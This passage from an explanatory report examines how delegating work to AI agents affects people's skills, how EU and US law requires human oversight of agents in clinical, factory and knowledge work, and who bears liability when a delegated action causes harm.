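| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked for explanations or concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored well may have been more curious or capable. The randomised comparison is stronger, but it tested participants minutes after the task and doesn't show what they remembered a month later. The experiment also didn't include help from a human colleague, who might also have prevented some learning by supplying the answer.

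The assistant was a chatbot using GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because users would spend less time working out what to ask. This prediction is plausible but untested.

Later research found both positive and negative effects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI access during a learning session did better on a later test without it. The session raised scores by about one standard deviation for students without AI, and by roughly a quarter more for those with it. A smaller gain remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the test rules reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

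*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this trial alongside others and reports that the gains were concentrated among students who used the AI to explain concepts. Students who had the AI write text lost their gains once they lost access to it. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, access to GPT-4 improved mathematics practice results by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. This is stronger evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers assigned the versions instead of letting students choose.

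Observational studies are less conclusive. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But people who struggled with the puzzles may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI during practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for major international contests.

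Fan argues that neither usage data nor experiments show whether AI is weakening skills across the population. Usage data cover millions of conversations but record only what people produce with AI. Experiments measure what people can do without it, but in small groups made up mostly of students.

### Operators, planners and maintenance staff

Comparable field studies of factory workers are hard to find, even though factories have used automation for much longer. Discussion of AI agents in manufacturing relies mostly on forecasts and professional opinion.

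One concern is the loss of tacit knowledge, which people have from experience but have never written down. For example, an operator may know from the sound of a press that the tool is wearing. Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, argues that a searchable manual cannot preserve everything such a worker knows. Holmes, a consultant who spent almost 30 years in textile and furniture manufacturing, recommends giving senior employees time to explain exceptions and giving new ones supervised practice. The advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that AI has eroded workers' knowledge.

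Specialists at the Latvian furniture maker EKJU taught the developers of its timber-grading system what to look for. If nobody there grades boards by hand for ten years, the company may have no one who can teach the system about a new defect or notice that it has begun to grade badly.

Manual takeover is easier to test. If an agent has set the mould temperature on a production line for a year, the plant could switch it off for a planned shift and record how long the operator takes to bring the parts within tolerance and how many she scraps. It could then compare her results with those of operators who still set the temperature themselves. Budzyń and his co-authors point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. The same could happen to machine operators, though adjusting a mould is quite different from flying an aircraft.

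Agents could also set the pace of work. A scheduling agent that assigns an operator's next job as soon as she finishes the last can remove her pauses, even if no manager has decided to speed up the line. She may also lose the chance to group similar jobs to reduce tool changes. To detect these effects, a plant would need to record how long operators pause between jobs and whether they can change the order without asking anyone, because it would learn little from output figures alone.

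Zhang raises a longer-term concern about coordination jobs such as planning and scheduling, which absorbed workers displaced by machines in earlier waves of automation. If agents now do the coordination, operators may have fewer chances to move into jobs with more discretion. Zhang's argument is a forecast, and most of the industrial agents researchers have described still assist people with these decisions.

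### Whether supervisors need the skills they delegate

Shen and Tamkin, like Mitchell and colleagues, worry that delegation could undermine the supervision it requires. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People still need to catch agents' errors.
2. Catching those errors takes much of the skill needed to do the task.
3. People gain and keep that skill by doing the task.
4. When they delegate the task, they do it less.
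5. Therefore, delegation makes people worse at catching agents' errors.

People need to catch agents' errors only while those errors matter and nothing else catches them. This need should shrink as agents improve, and a human reviewer can make a very accurate system's results worse. But people may still need to take over when a system stops working altogether, for example to get patients home safely if a hospital's discharge agent fails.

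A reviewer can sometimes catch an error without being able to do the task. For example, they can compare a sales figure with the original accounts without knowing how to value a company. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people outside software occupations were nearly as successful as programmers at producing code, partly because knowledge of the subject mattered more. However, finding out why a program fails requires understanding the code, and an endoscopist who can't recognise a flat adenoma won't know that the software has missed one.

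The evidence that people need practice is strongest for beginners. Shen and Tamkin's participants learned less when AI solved their problems for them, but the experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss after the AI was removed. People can also learn in ways other than practice, since some of Shen and Tamkin's participants who used AI learned well by asking for explanations.

How much practice people lose depends on what they delegate. A programmer who asks an assistant about concepts still writes the code, but one who gives an agent the whole task may write none of it. Losing practice is therefore more worrying with agents than with the tools in these experiments. The concern is strongest when beginners delegate whole tasks in which only a skilled person could spot the errors, and much weaker when experienced people delegate work that a separate program can check.

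One reply is that new supervisory skills replace the old ones. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and suggest that endoscopists with AI might spend less time scanning each image and more time exposing the whole bowel lining, telling harmless growths from dangerous ones and choosing the next step. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots. Some of the German clinicians also expected to get better at recognising a system's limits and deciding when to intervene.

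This reply is right about many tasks. Once accountants stopped adding columns by hand, they could spend more time on tax strategy. But a calculator is almost never wrong, so an accountant doesn't need to be good at arithmetic to supervise it. Agents can make plausible mistakes, and spotting one may take the skill that people have stopped practising. The reply also depends on people acquiring the new skills. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured whether endoscopists got better at the tasks they were supposed to focus on instead.

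Most professionals who supervise agents well today learned their jobs before agents existed, so a company could rely on them for years without noticing that their successors were learning less. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom said that learning through AI tended to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Twelve no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still asked about business rules and the design of the whole system, which may be more useful for a future supervisor to know. But thirteen people's impressions can't show whether these conversations make up for the lost practice.

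A company could test the argument by giving the same flawed outputs to people who have supervised an agent for a year and to similar people who still do the task themselves. If the supervisors catch as many errors, they have probably kept or replaced the skills they need. If they catch fewer, the company could schedule regular work without the agent, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for colonoscopy, and measure performance with and without AI.

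Switching AI off for training could cause endoscopists to miss polyps in some patients. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 39.5% with it. Simulated examinations would avoid this risk, provided that the skills carry over to real patients.

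## What the law requires of human oversight in each sector

Employers decide much about how people supervise agents, but the law sets some minimum requirements that apply before any harm occurs. Governments can approve the product, for example by requiring a manufacturer to show that a medical device is safe before selling it. They can license the person, so that only certain professionals may prescribe drugs. Or they can regulate the workplace or process, for example by making an employer assess the risks of a press before anyone works at it.

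The law regulates clinical work mainly by licensing clinicians, although many clinical devices also need approval. It regulates factory work mainly through product rules, backed by employers' safety duties. In knowledge work, the legal and audit professions rely on licensing, but most software developers and consultants need neither a licence nor an approved tool.

The European Union's AI Act applies across all three sectors. It requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk, and most of its rules for those systems don't apply yet.

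### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 sets out the oversight duty, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces its text as of July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

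Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rank emergency patients by urgency, and a senior nurse oversees it.

- **Understand and monitor (a).** She must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, and to detect unexpected behaviour, such as a night on which it ranks no child as urgent.
- **Stay aware of automation bias (b).** She must be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output.
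- **Interpret (c).** She must be able to tell, for example, whether a low score means a mild illness or missing data.
- **Override (d).** She must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the agent, or to disregard, override or reverse its ranking.
- **Stop (e).** She must be able to interrupt the agent with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. In this case, a safe state would have to leave the staff with a usable list of patients.

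Paragraph 5 of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. No other part of Article 14 explicitly requires a person to confirm each case, so the nurse need not approve each ranking, and the hospital can comply by keeping her on the loop.

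Article 14 gives the nurse information and the power to intervene, which are some of the conditions for catching an error. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of patients per overseer, and neither protects the nurse from a manager who dislikes overrides.

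The clause on automation bias is the weakest, because knowing about the bias doesn't give a tired nurse more time to check the AI's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. The EU has also softened a related duty on training. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

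Companies also lack a harmonised standard for Article 14, meaning a technical standard the EU has formally recognised. Under the Act, a system that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for AI providers had appeared, and it covers quality management.

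### Which uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. Or it can serve one of the purposes in Annex III of the Act, a closed list that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces.

The rules for the listed purposes were due to apply in August 2026, and the rules for products in August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, largely because the standards and national authorities weren't ready.

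| Sector | High-risk by purpose, from 2 December 2027 | High-risk as a product, from 2 August 2028 | Usually not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical work | Ranking emergency patients; deciding for a public authority who is eligible for healthcare | Diagnostic or treatment software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Booking appointments; ordering office supplies |
| Factory work | Assigning tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits; evaluating their performance | A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell, under separate machinery rules | Scheduling machines; saving energy where a failure endangers nobody |
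| Knowledge work | Ranking job applicants; scoring a person's credit; pricing life or health insurance; helping a judge apply the law | Very little | Drafting a client's contract; valuing a company; writing ordinary business software |

Small differences in use can determine whether a system is on the list. An agent that researches case law for a judge is on it, but one that does the same research for a barrister generally isn't. Credit scoring is high-risk when it concerns a person but not when it concerns only a company, so the consultant's report on the twelve bakeries would fall outside the list. In one of the European Commission's health examples, a system that checks whether people are eligible for a mammogram is high-risk, while one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not.

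Adding a human reviewer doesn't normally change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on the system's purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, among other grounds, but not if the system profiles people. Requiring someone to approve the output isn't enough to qualify. The law firm DLA Piper points out that a recruitment tool can therefore be high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final choice.

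The draft also prevents companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a job between agents. If one agent extracts facts from job applications, another scores the applicants and a third sends the rejections, the European Commission would assess all three as one system because they serve one purpose together. That includes the first agent, even though its work might seem merely preparatory.

General office agents are harder to classify. The draft guidelines treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it markets an agent for almost any task without consistently excluding them. Excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants. An employer that turns an ordinary office agent into a recruitment tool may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design for oversight. The European Commission stresses that the guidelines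 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Many older systems will be exempt from the new rules for some time. If a company lawfully sells a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same system until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption is more useful for a scanner with fixed software than for an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months, though regulators will have to decide which replacements count as significant changes.

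### How the Omnibus separated machines from medical devices

Before the Omnibus, AI in machinery and medical devices was in Section A of the AI Act's first annex. High-risk products in that section must meet the Act's requirements as well as their own sector's rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

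Medical devices stayed in Section A. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B as well, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The industry association MedTech Europe also wanted a single set of rules for devices, and complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices had not. The Omnibus offers device makers a smaller concession by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where equivalent rules for a product allow particular AI Act duties to be limited without reducing protection.

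A hospital's diagnostic system will have to meet Article 14, while a robot's safety system will have to meet equivalent requirements that the Commission has yet to add to machinery law. The level of protection should be consistent, but nobody can compare the two texts until the Commission has written the second.

The division also exists within a single factory. An agent that assigns jobs according to each worker's past speed is a listed use, so Article 14 will apply to it directly from December 2027. But the person with the power to override it will probably be a manager, not the worker whose job it changes. The Act gives workers a weaker protection by requiring employers to tell them and their representatives before starting to use a high-risk system at work.

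### When clinical software needs approval in the United States

In the US, a clinician's ability to review software can remove the need for approval. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
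2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends continuing a patient's amlodipine could be exempt from the FDA's device rules if it shows the physician the blood pressure readings and the guideline behind the advice. A program that gives only a risk score, without explaining how it was calculated, probably would not qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation slightly. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

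An agent that sends the prescription itself can't rely on this exclusion for that step, because it is no longer just advising a professional. On Liu and Liu's gradient, the exclusion fits advisory decision support (A1) but does not extend to standing delegation (A3).

The fourth condition requires only that the physician be able to review the advice, so the software can remain exempt even if she accepts every recommendation without opening the guideline. Given the experiments on human checking, the ability to review is a weak substitute for testing the product. The EU is stricter on this point because a provider can't escape high-risk status simply by adding a reviewer.

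Regulatory approval doesn't always require a clinician to review a system's output. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The insulin agent UpDoc is a more recent example. In these cases, evidence about the product partly replaces a clinician's approval.

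That evidence is most useful if the product stays much the same. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that regulators developed approval for relatively stable technologies with a defined use. The FDA now lets manufacturers submit a change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will test them. This works for planned changes, such as retraining a model on images from a new scanner, but less well when an agent's behaviour changes because its developer has revised the underlying model or a hospital has connected it to new tools. Yang and colleagues also find that oversight standards, limits on autonomy and rules for escalation remain unclear for clinical agents.

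### Decisions that only a clinician may make

American states decide who may practise medicine, and their licensing laws generally reserve diagnosis and prescribing for qualified people. Approval of a product does not exempt it from these laws. This is why Utah had to waive its own rules before Doctronic's system could authorise prescription renewals.

Some states have added explicit limits on AI. A California law in force since January 2025 covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting clinician's recommendation. The law does not reserve approvals for these professionals, so it requires human judgement mainly where a mistake would leave a patient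 without treatment.

Illinois went further for psychotherapy in 2025 with a law that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan. An agent could still handle a therapist's appointments and billing.

Such laws protect decision authority more clearly than Article 14 does, because they bar the system from completing the reserved decision without a professional. But they can't guarantee real authority, since an insurer could technically comply by giving one physician hundreds of proposed denials to review each day.

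### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It includes some rules for machines that learn, so factories will have rules to follow before the AI requirements due in 2028.

The strictest rules apply to safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. For example, a press might use a camera that learns to recognise hands and stops the tool when it detects one. An independent body must assess such a component before the manufacturer can sell it. For many other hazardous machines, manufacturers may assess the product themselves if they follow harmonised standards.

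The Regulation also requires a machine with a self-evolving control system to stay within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must make it possible to correct the machine at all times, and software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions. For machines at least, these rules make operating limits a legal requirement, but they do not require a person to approve each movement.

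Most factory agents will fall outside these rules because they don't perform a safety function. As an example of a safety component, the European Commission gives a camera system that stops or slows a robot when it detects a person. It excludes systems that only improve performance, but a system can also qualify if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. An agent that adjusts a mould's temperature to reduce defects is probably not a safety component if the worst result is a batch of warped housings, but it may be one if a wrong temperature could burst a pressurised part.

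A factory can also acquire a manufacturer's duties by modifying a machine it already owns. A digital change can have this effect if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard, or increases a risk enough to need significant new protective measures. A plant that connects an agent to a press controller should therefore find out whether the press now legally counts as a different machine before letting the agent change any settings.

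Technical standards are more restrictive about AI in safety functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the reliability of electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. At the top three, it recommends against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. Companies can still put an agent above a conventional safety system if the agent can't change or disable that system.

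Emergency stops are the clearest legal protection for an operator's power to intervene. Under the Machinery Regulation, most machines need a visible, quickly accessible stop device that works in every operating mode. Releasing the device must only permit a restart, not cause one. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, also requires a protective stop, which devices such as light curtains can trigger automatically.

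An emergency stop should not be the main safeguard. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, treats them as an addition to guards and other protection because a person may press the button too late. The button can also stop a robot's arm while the agent may go on reassigning jobs and ordering steel, unless the plant connects the stop to those functions too.

Employers have separate duties to assess risks and train workers to use equipment safely. In Germany, employee-elected works councils also have a right of co-determination over when the working day starts and ends. If a scheduling agent like the one Jung describes moved people's shifts in a German plant, the employer would normally need the council's agreement to the arrangement. This gives workers a collective say before the agent acts, which a stop button does not provide.

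### Supervision in law and audit

A law firm can generally use an AI agent without a regulator's approval, but its lawyers' professional duties still apply. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to be competent and to make reasonable efforts to supervise non-lawyers who assist them. In 2024 the Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied these rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the tool's capabilities and limits well enough to use it competently, and check its output to a degree that suits the tool and the task.

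The opinion accepts that a lawyer can sometimes rely on an AI tool she has already tested instead of reading everything herself. If the tool summarises a large set of contracts, for example, she may not have to read every one, provided she has already compared its summaries with a smaller sample and found them accurate. Court filings are different, because a lawyer who signs one in a US federal court certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry, and a successful test on contracts would not excuse citing a precedent the tool invented.

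Auditors have similar duties under ISA 220, an international auditing standard. The partner in charge takes overall responsibility for the audit's quality and must ensure that someone directs, supervises and reviews the team's work. The partner must personally review the records of significant matters and judgements, but not every working paper. If an agent matched 40,000 invoices to payments, the partner could leave others to review the routine matches but would still have to review a significant judgement about whether a customer could pay. The standard also warns auditors about automation bias.

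Both professions regulate the practitioner's judgement and let her choose her tools. This flexibility lets a partner check a new agent more closely than an established one, but it depends on her knowing how closely to check. Software developers and management consultants usually have no comparable licence. Their contracts, their employers' policies and general data and consumer protection laws may limit what an agent does, but generally no professional body can stop them from practising for failing to supervise one.

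Most office software has no approval process because product regulation is aimed mainly at physical dangers, such as a press that crushes a hand. Spreadsheet errors usually cost money and can often be corrected. A regulator would also struggle to define what it was approving, since the same program may draft both a party invitation and a loan agreement. The AI Act addresses this by listing certain uses to regulate instead of regulating every copy of the software.

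### An agent too fast to review

Suppose an agent gives each of a plant's 300 workers a new job every half hour, based partly on their past speed. This is a high-risk use. The agent makes 600 assignments an hour, and a supervisor who spent ten seconds on each would need 100 minutes to review them.

The agent could still meet most of Article 14. For clause (a), the supervisor needs to detect anomalies, which she can do with summaries and alarms. For example, an alarm could go off when workers over 55 are getting most of the heavy lifting, a pattern she might never notice by reading single assignments. For clause (c), she needs an explanation she can interpret when she examines a case. Clause (b) adds little, because being aware of automation bias can't help her judge assignments she never sees.

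Clause (d) is the hardest to meet. It could mean that she must have a practical chance to override every assignment before it takes effect, which would rule this agent out. A more natural reading is that she must be able to override any assignment she chooses, without having to examine them all. Even then, overriding a harmful assignment can't prevent the injury if she learns about it only after the worker has hurt his back.

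Clause (e) requires a stop button, which she can press however fast the agent works. But if she takes ten minutes to notice a fault, the agent will have made another 100 assignments. The plant must also decide what counts as a safe state. Freezing the schedule might leave someone on a strenuous job all afternoon, so returning to the last schedule a person approved may be safer.

Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight arguably consistent with Article 14. Paragraph 3 supports them most strongly, because it ties oversight to the system's autonomy and context without requiring anyone to watch each action. But paragraph 4(d) and (e) still call for someone who can override and stop the agent while it is in use, so limits set in advance would not be enough on their own. No court has yet ruled on the question.

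The plant could meet clause (d) more convincingly by slowing down only the assignments that matter most. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always pauses the agent at a fixed step, from escalation, in which the agent decides when to pause. A checkpoint before any heavy-lifting assignment would work even if the agent were wrongly confident. If 12 of the 600 assignments each hour involved heavy lifting, the supervisor could spend two minutes on each and still have 36 minutes for other work. Safin and Balta also suggest having agents write changes as drafts that people can amend before they become final.

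Financial regulators faced a similar problem with trading software that places orders faster than anyone can read them. EU rules require investment firms to set limits on orders in advance, monitor trading in real time with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. The advance limits matter more than the ability to cancel. In 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Throughout that time, its staff had the authority to stop the software, but they took too long to find out what was wrong.

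## Who answers when a delegated action causes harm

Oversight rules apply before an agent acts. If the agent then harms someone, people want to know who is to blame, who should face discipline and who must pay. These can be three different people or organisations.

### Blame, professional duty and liability

Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for what happened. Most philosophers think it requires some control over the event and some knowledge of what one was doing. Professional responsibility means having the duties that come with a licence or role, such as a lawyer's duty to check her citations. A professional body or a court can punish a breach even if nobody suffered a loss. Legal responsibility, or liability, is the duty to pay or accept a sanction for harm.

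Suppose a hospital manager gives a nurse 400 discharge letters a day to approve, and she fails to notice that an AI agent has listed the wrong drug in one of them. The manager may deserve most of the blame. The nurse may have to explain herself to the licensing body, because her name is on the letter. The hospital will probably pay, because it employs them both.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the blame falls on a person.

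One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

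Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so anything that goes wrong afterward counts as the pilot's error. Escalation by an agent could have the same effect. If an agent meets its specification by sending a difficult case to a nurse, its developer can count this as a success even if she has no time to deal with it.

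In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

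Blame for an accident doesn't always fall on the person operating the machine. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known about the error, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents.

Elish chose a few dramatic accidents and wrote about public perceptions of blame, not court decisions, so the article doesn't show how often moral crumple zones occur. Some of the people involved also made mistakes. Video showed the Uber driver looking down shortly before the crash, so the term shouldn't be used to excuse everyone who works with an automated system. If a physician had time to read an agent's draft but chose not to, they deserve some of the blame for an error in it, and much more than a physician who had eight seconds per patient.

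### What workers need when a system decides

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee interviewed 16 workers in the United States who had each used an AI system at work for at least three months. The interviews took place at work, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. Lee then compared who made decisions, who could contest them and who had to explain them.

| Position of the system | Participants | Who decides | What the workers answered for | What they wanted |
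|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 physicians, two of them radiologists | The physician | Their own decisions | Warnings about when the system may be unreliable, with brief signals for experts and fuller reasons for trainees |
| Arbiter | 5 bank employees | The system approves or refuses loans | Explaining refusals to customers | Reasons and next steps to give customers, and a way to correct for missing context |
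| Manager | 2 crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst | The system sets the expected course of action | Following it, or justifying a departure from it | A way to see and challenge patterns in its decisions, and more contact with managers and colleagues |

The bank employees had the least authority over the decisions they had to explain. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one of whom got a loan while the other didn't. He didn't know why, so he could only apologise. Other employees thought the system had overlooked the reason for a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, but they had few ways to record this or change the result.

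In the manager role, workers could sometimes depart from the system's recommendation. The recruiting director said his team usually followed it, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. A recruiter who follows a bad recommendation may therefore face less criticism than one who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

Better explanations would help a radiologist check the system's reasoning against her own. They would also help a loan officer tell the customer why a loan was refused, but an explanation alone won't let him correct an unfair refusal.

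The study covers decision systems already in use, such as diagnostic software and automated loan approval, many of which are not agents. It includes no factory work; the supply chain analyst's job is the closest. Each role also corresponds largely to one sector, so Lee can't tell whether the bank employees' needs came from the system's position or from banking. Still, the German clinicians whom Mache and colleagues interviewed similarly expected to remain responsible for actions they delegated.

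### A patient harmed by a renewal

Suppose physicians at a hospital sign a protocol in January that lets an agent renew apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. In June a patient's kidneys have begun to fail, but the agent renews her prescription because it does not have her latest test result, which is in another hospital's records. The drug builds up in her body and she has a serious bleed.

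She could sue a physician for malpractice (professional negligence). She would generally have to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent physician and injured her as a result. She would struggle to prove this against the physician on duty in June, who never saw the renewal, unless that physician had ignored a warning. The physicians who signed the protocol are at greater risk of liability if competent colleagues would have required a recent kidney test.

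Under employer liability, the hospital could have to pay for harm that its employees negligently caused at work, even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. But an agent is not an employee, so if no person was careless, employer liability may give the patient nothing. The hospital could also be negligent in its own right, for example if managers knew that the agent couldn't see outside records and let it run anyway.

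That leaves product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, usually without proof that it was careless. The agent's developer might reply that the agent worked as specified and that the hospital chose to connect it to incomplete records. American courts also have not settled when software counts as a product.

In Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that health-care providers are still the liable party in most US states. He describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control agents and be responsible for them. He sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a possible sign that developers will begin to share the liability.

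Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, describe an "accountability vacuum". In late 2025 they interviewed 20 people in the US, including developers, researchers and clinicians, and found little agreement on what "agentic" means. They argue that this lets each group place responsibility elsewhere. Developers can say the system is just a tool, and hospitals can point to marketing that promised autonomy. But the researchers also note that clinicians remain liable no matter how they use the system's advice. Their position is therefore closer to a moral crumple zone, where people take the blame for failures they had little control over, than to a vacuum.

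Clinicians can also be liable both for following bad AI advice and for ignoring good advice, though the two risks may not be equal. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. This would give physicians a legal reason to accept output they doubt.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to shield physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that the group also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors when they require staff to use a particular product. The insurance matters to patients because a shield for physicians could otherwise leave them with nobody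 to sue. But the shield would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. If a developer's instructions require physicians to verify every output, a physician who misses an error may not have used the product as intended, and could lose the protection.

### An operator burned at a moulding machine

Suppose an integrator, a company that combines machines and software into a working line, connects an agent to a plastic-moulding machine in a factory. The agent raises the pressure to reduce defects. A worn seal fails, and hot plastic burns the operator.

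The operator is the victim here, not a possible defendant like the clinician in the previous example. In Germany and most US states, she can claim medical costs and part of her lost wages through a workers' compensation scheme without proving that anyone was careless. In exchange, she generally can't sue her employer, except in cases such as deliberate harm. She can usually claim despite her own lapse of attention, so she is better protected financially than the patient. Her colleagues may still blame her for not pressing the stop button.

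She can still sue other companies. The machine maker might be liable if it should have fitted a valve to release excess pressure. The integrator might be liable if it let the agent request pressures outside the machine's safe range, and the agent's developer might be liable if the software did not apply a limit it had received. Each may blame the others or the employer's poor maintenance of the seal. To decide between these claims, an expert would need records of the pressure the agent requested, the pressure the controller allowed and the limits in force at the time.

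If an agent ruins a batch of parts but injures no one, the dispute is between companies, and their contracts largely decide who pays. A plant that buys an agent should therefore specify in the contract who pays for scrap and lost production, since workers' compensation covers neither.

### A buyer misled by a report

In the bakery example, suppose the consultant misses the invented sales figures for the twelfth bakery, and the supermarket company overpays by €1 million for the business. Its contract is with the consulting firm, so it would claim against that firm for breach of contract or professional negligence. The firm could hardly defend itself by blaming the agent, because the client paid for a report that a professional had checked.

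The consultant might lose her job but would rarely pay the €1 million herself. Her firm or its insurer would pay, up to any limit in the contract. The supermarket might bear part of the loss if its own finance staff had the bakery's accounts but never compared them with the report.

The model provider, whose language model runs the agent, is the least likely to pay. Its terms commonly make customers responsible for checking output and cap any damages. The consulting firm therefore takes on much of the risk of errors in a model it can't inspect, and its best protection is to check the figures before it sends the report.

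### What EU product liability law changes in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

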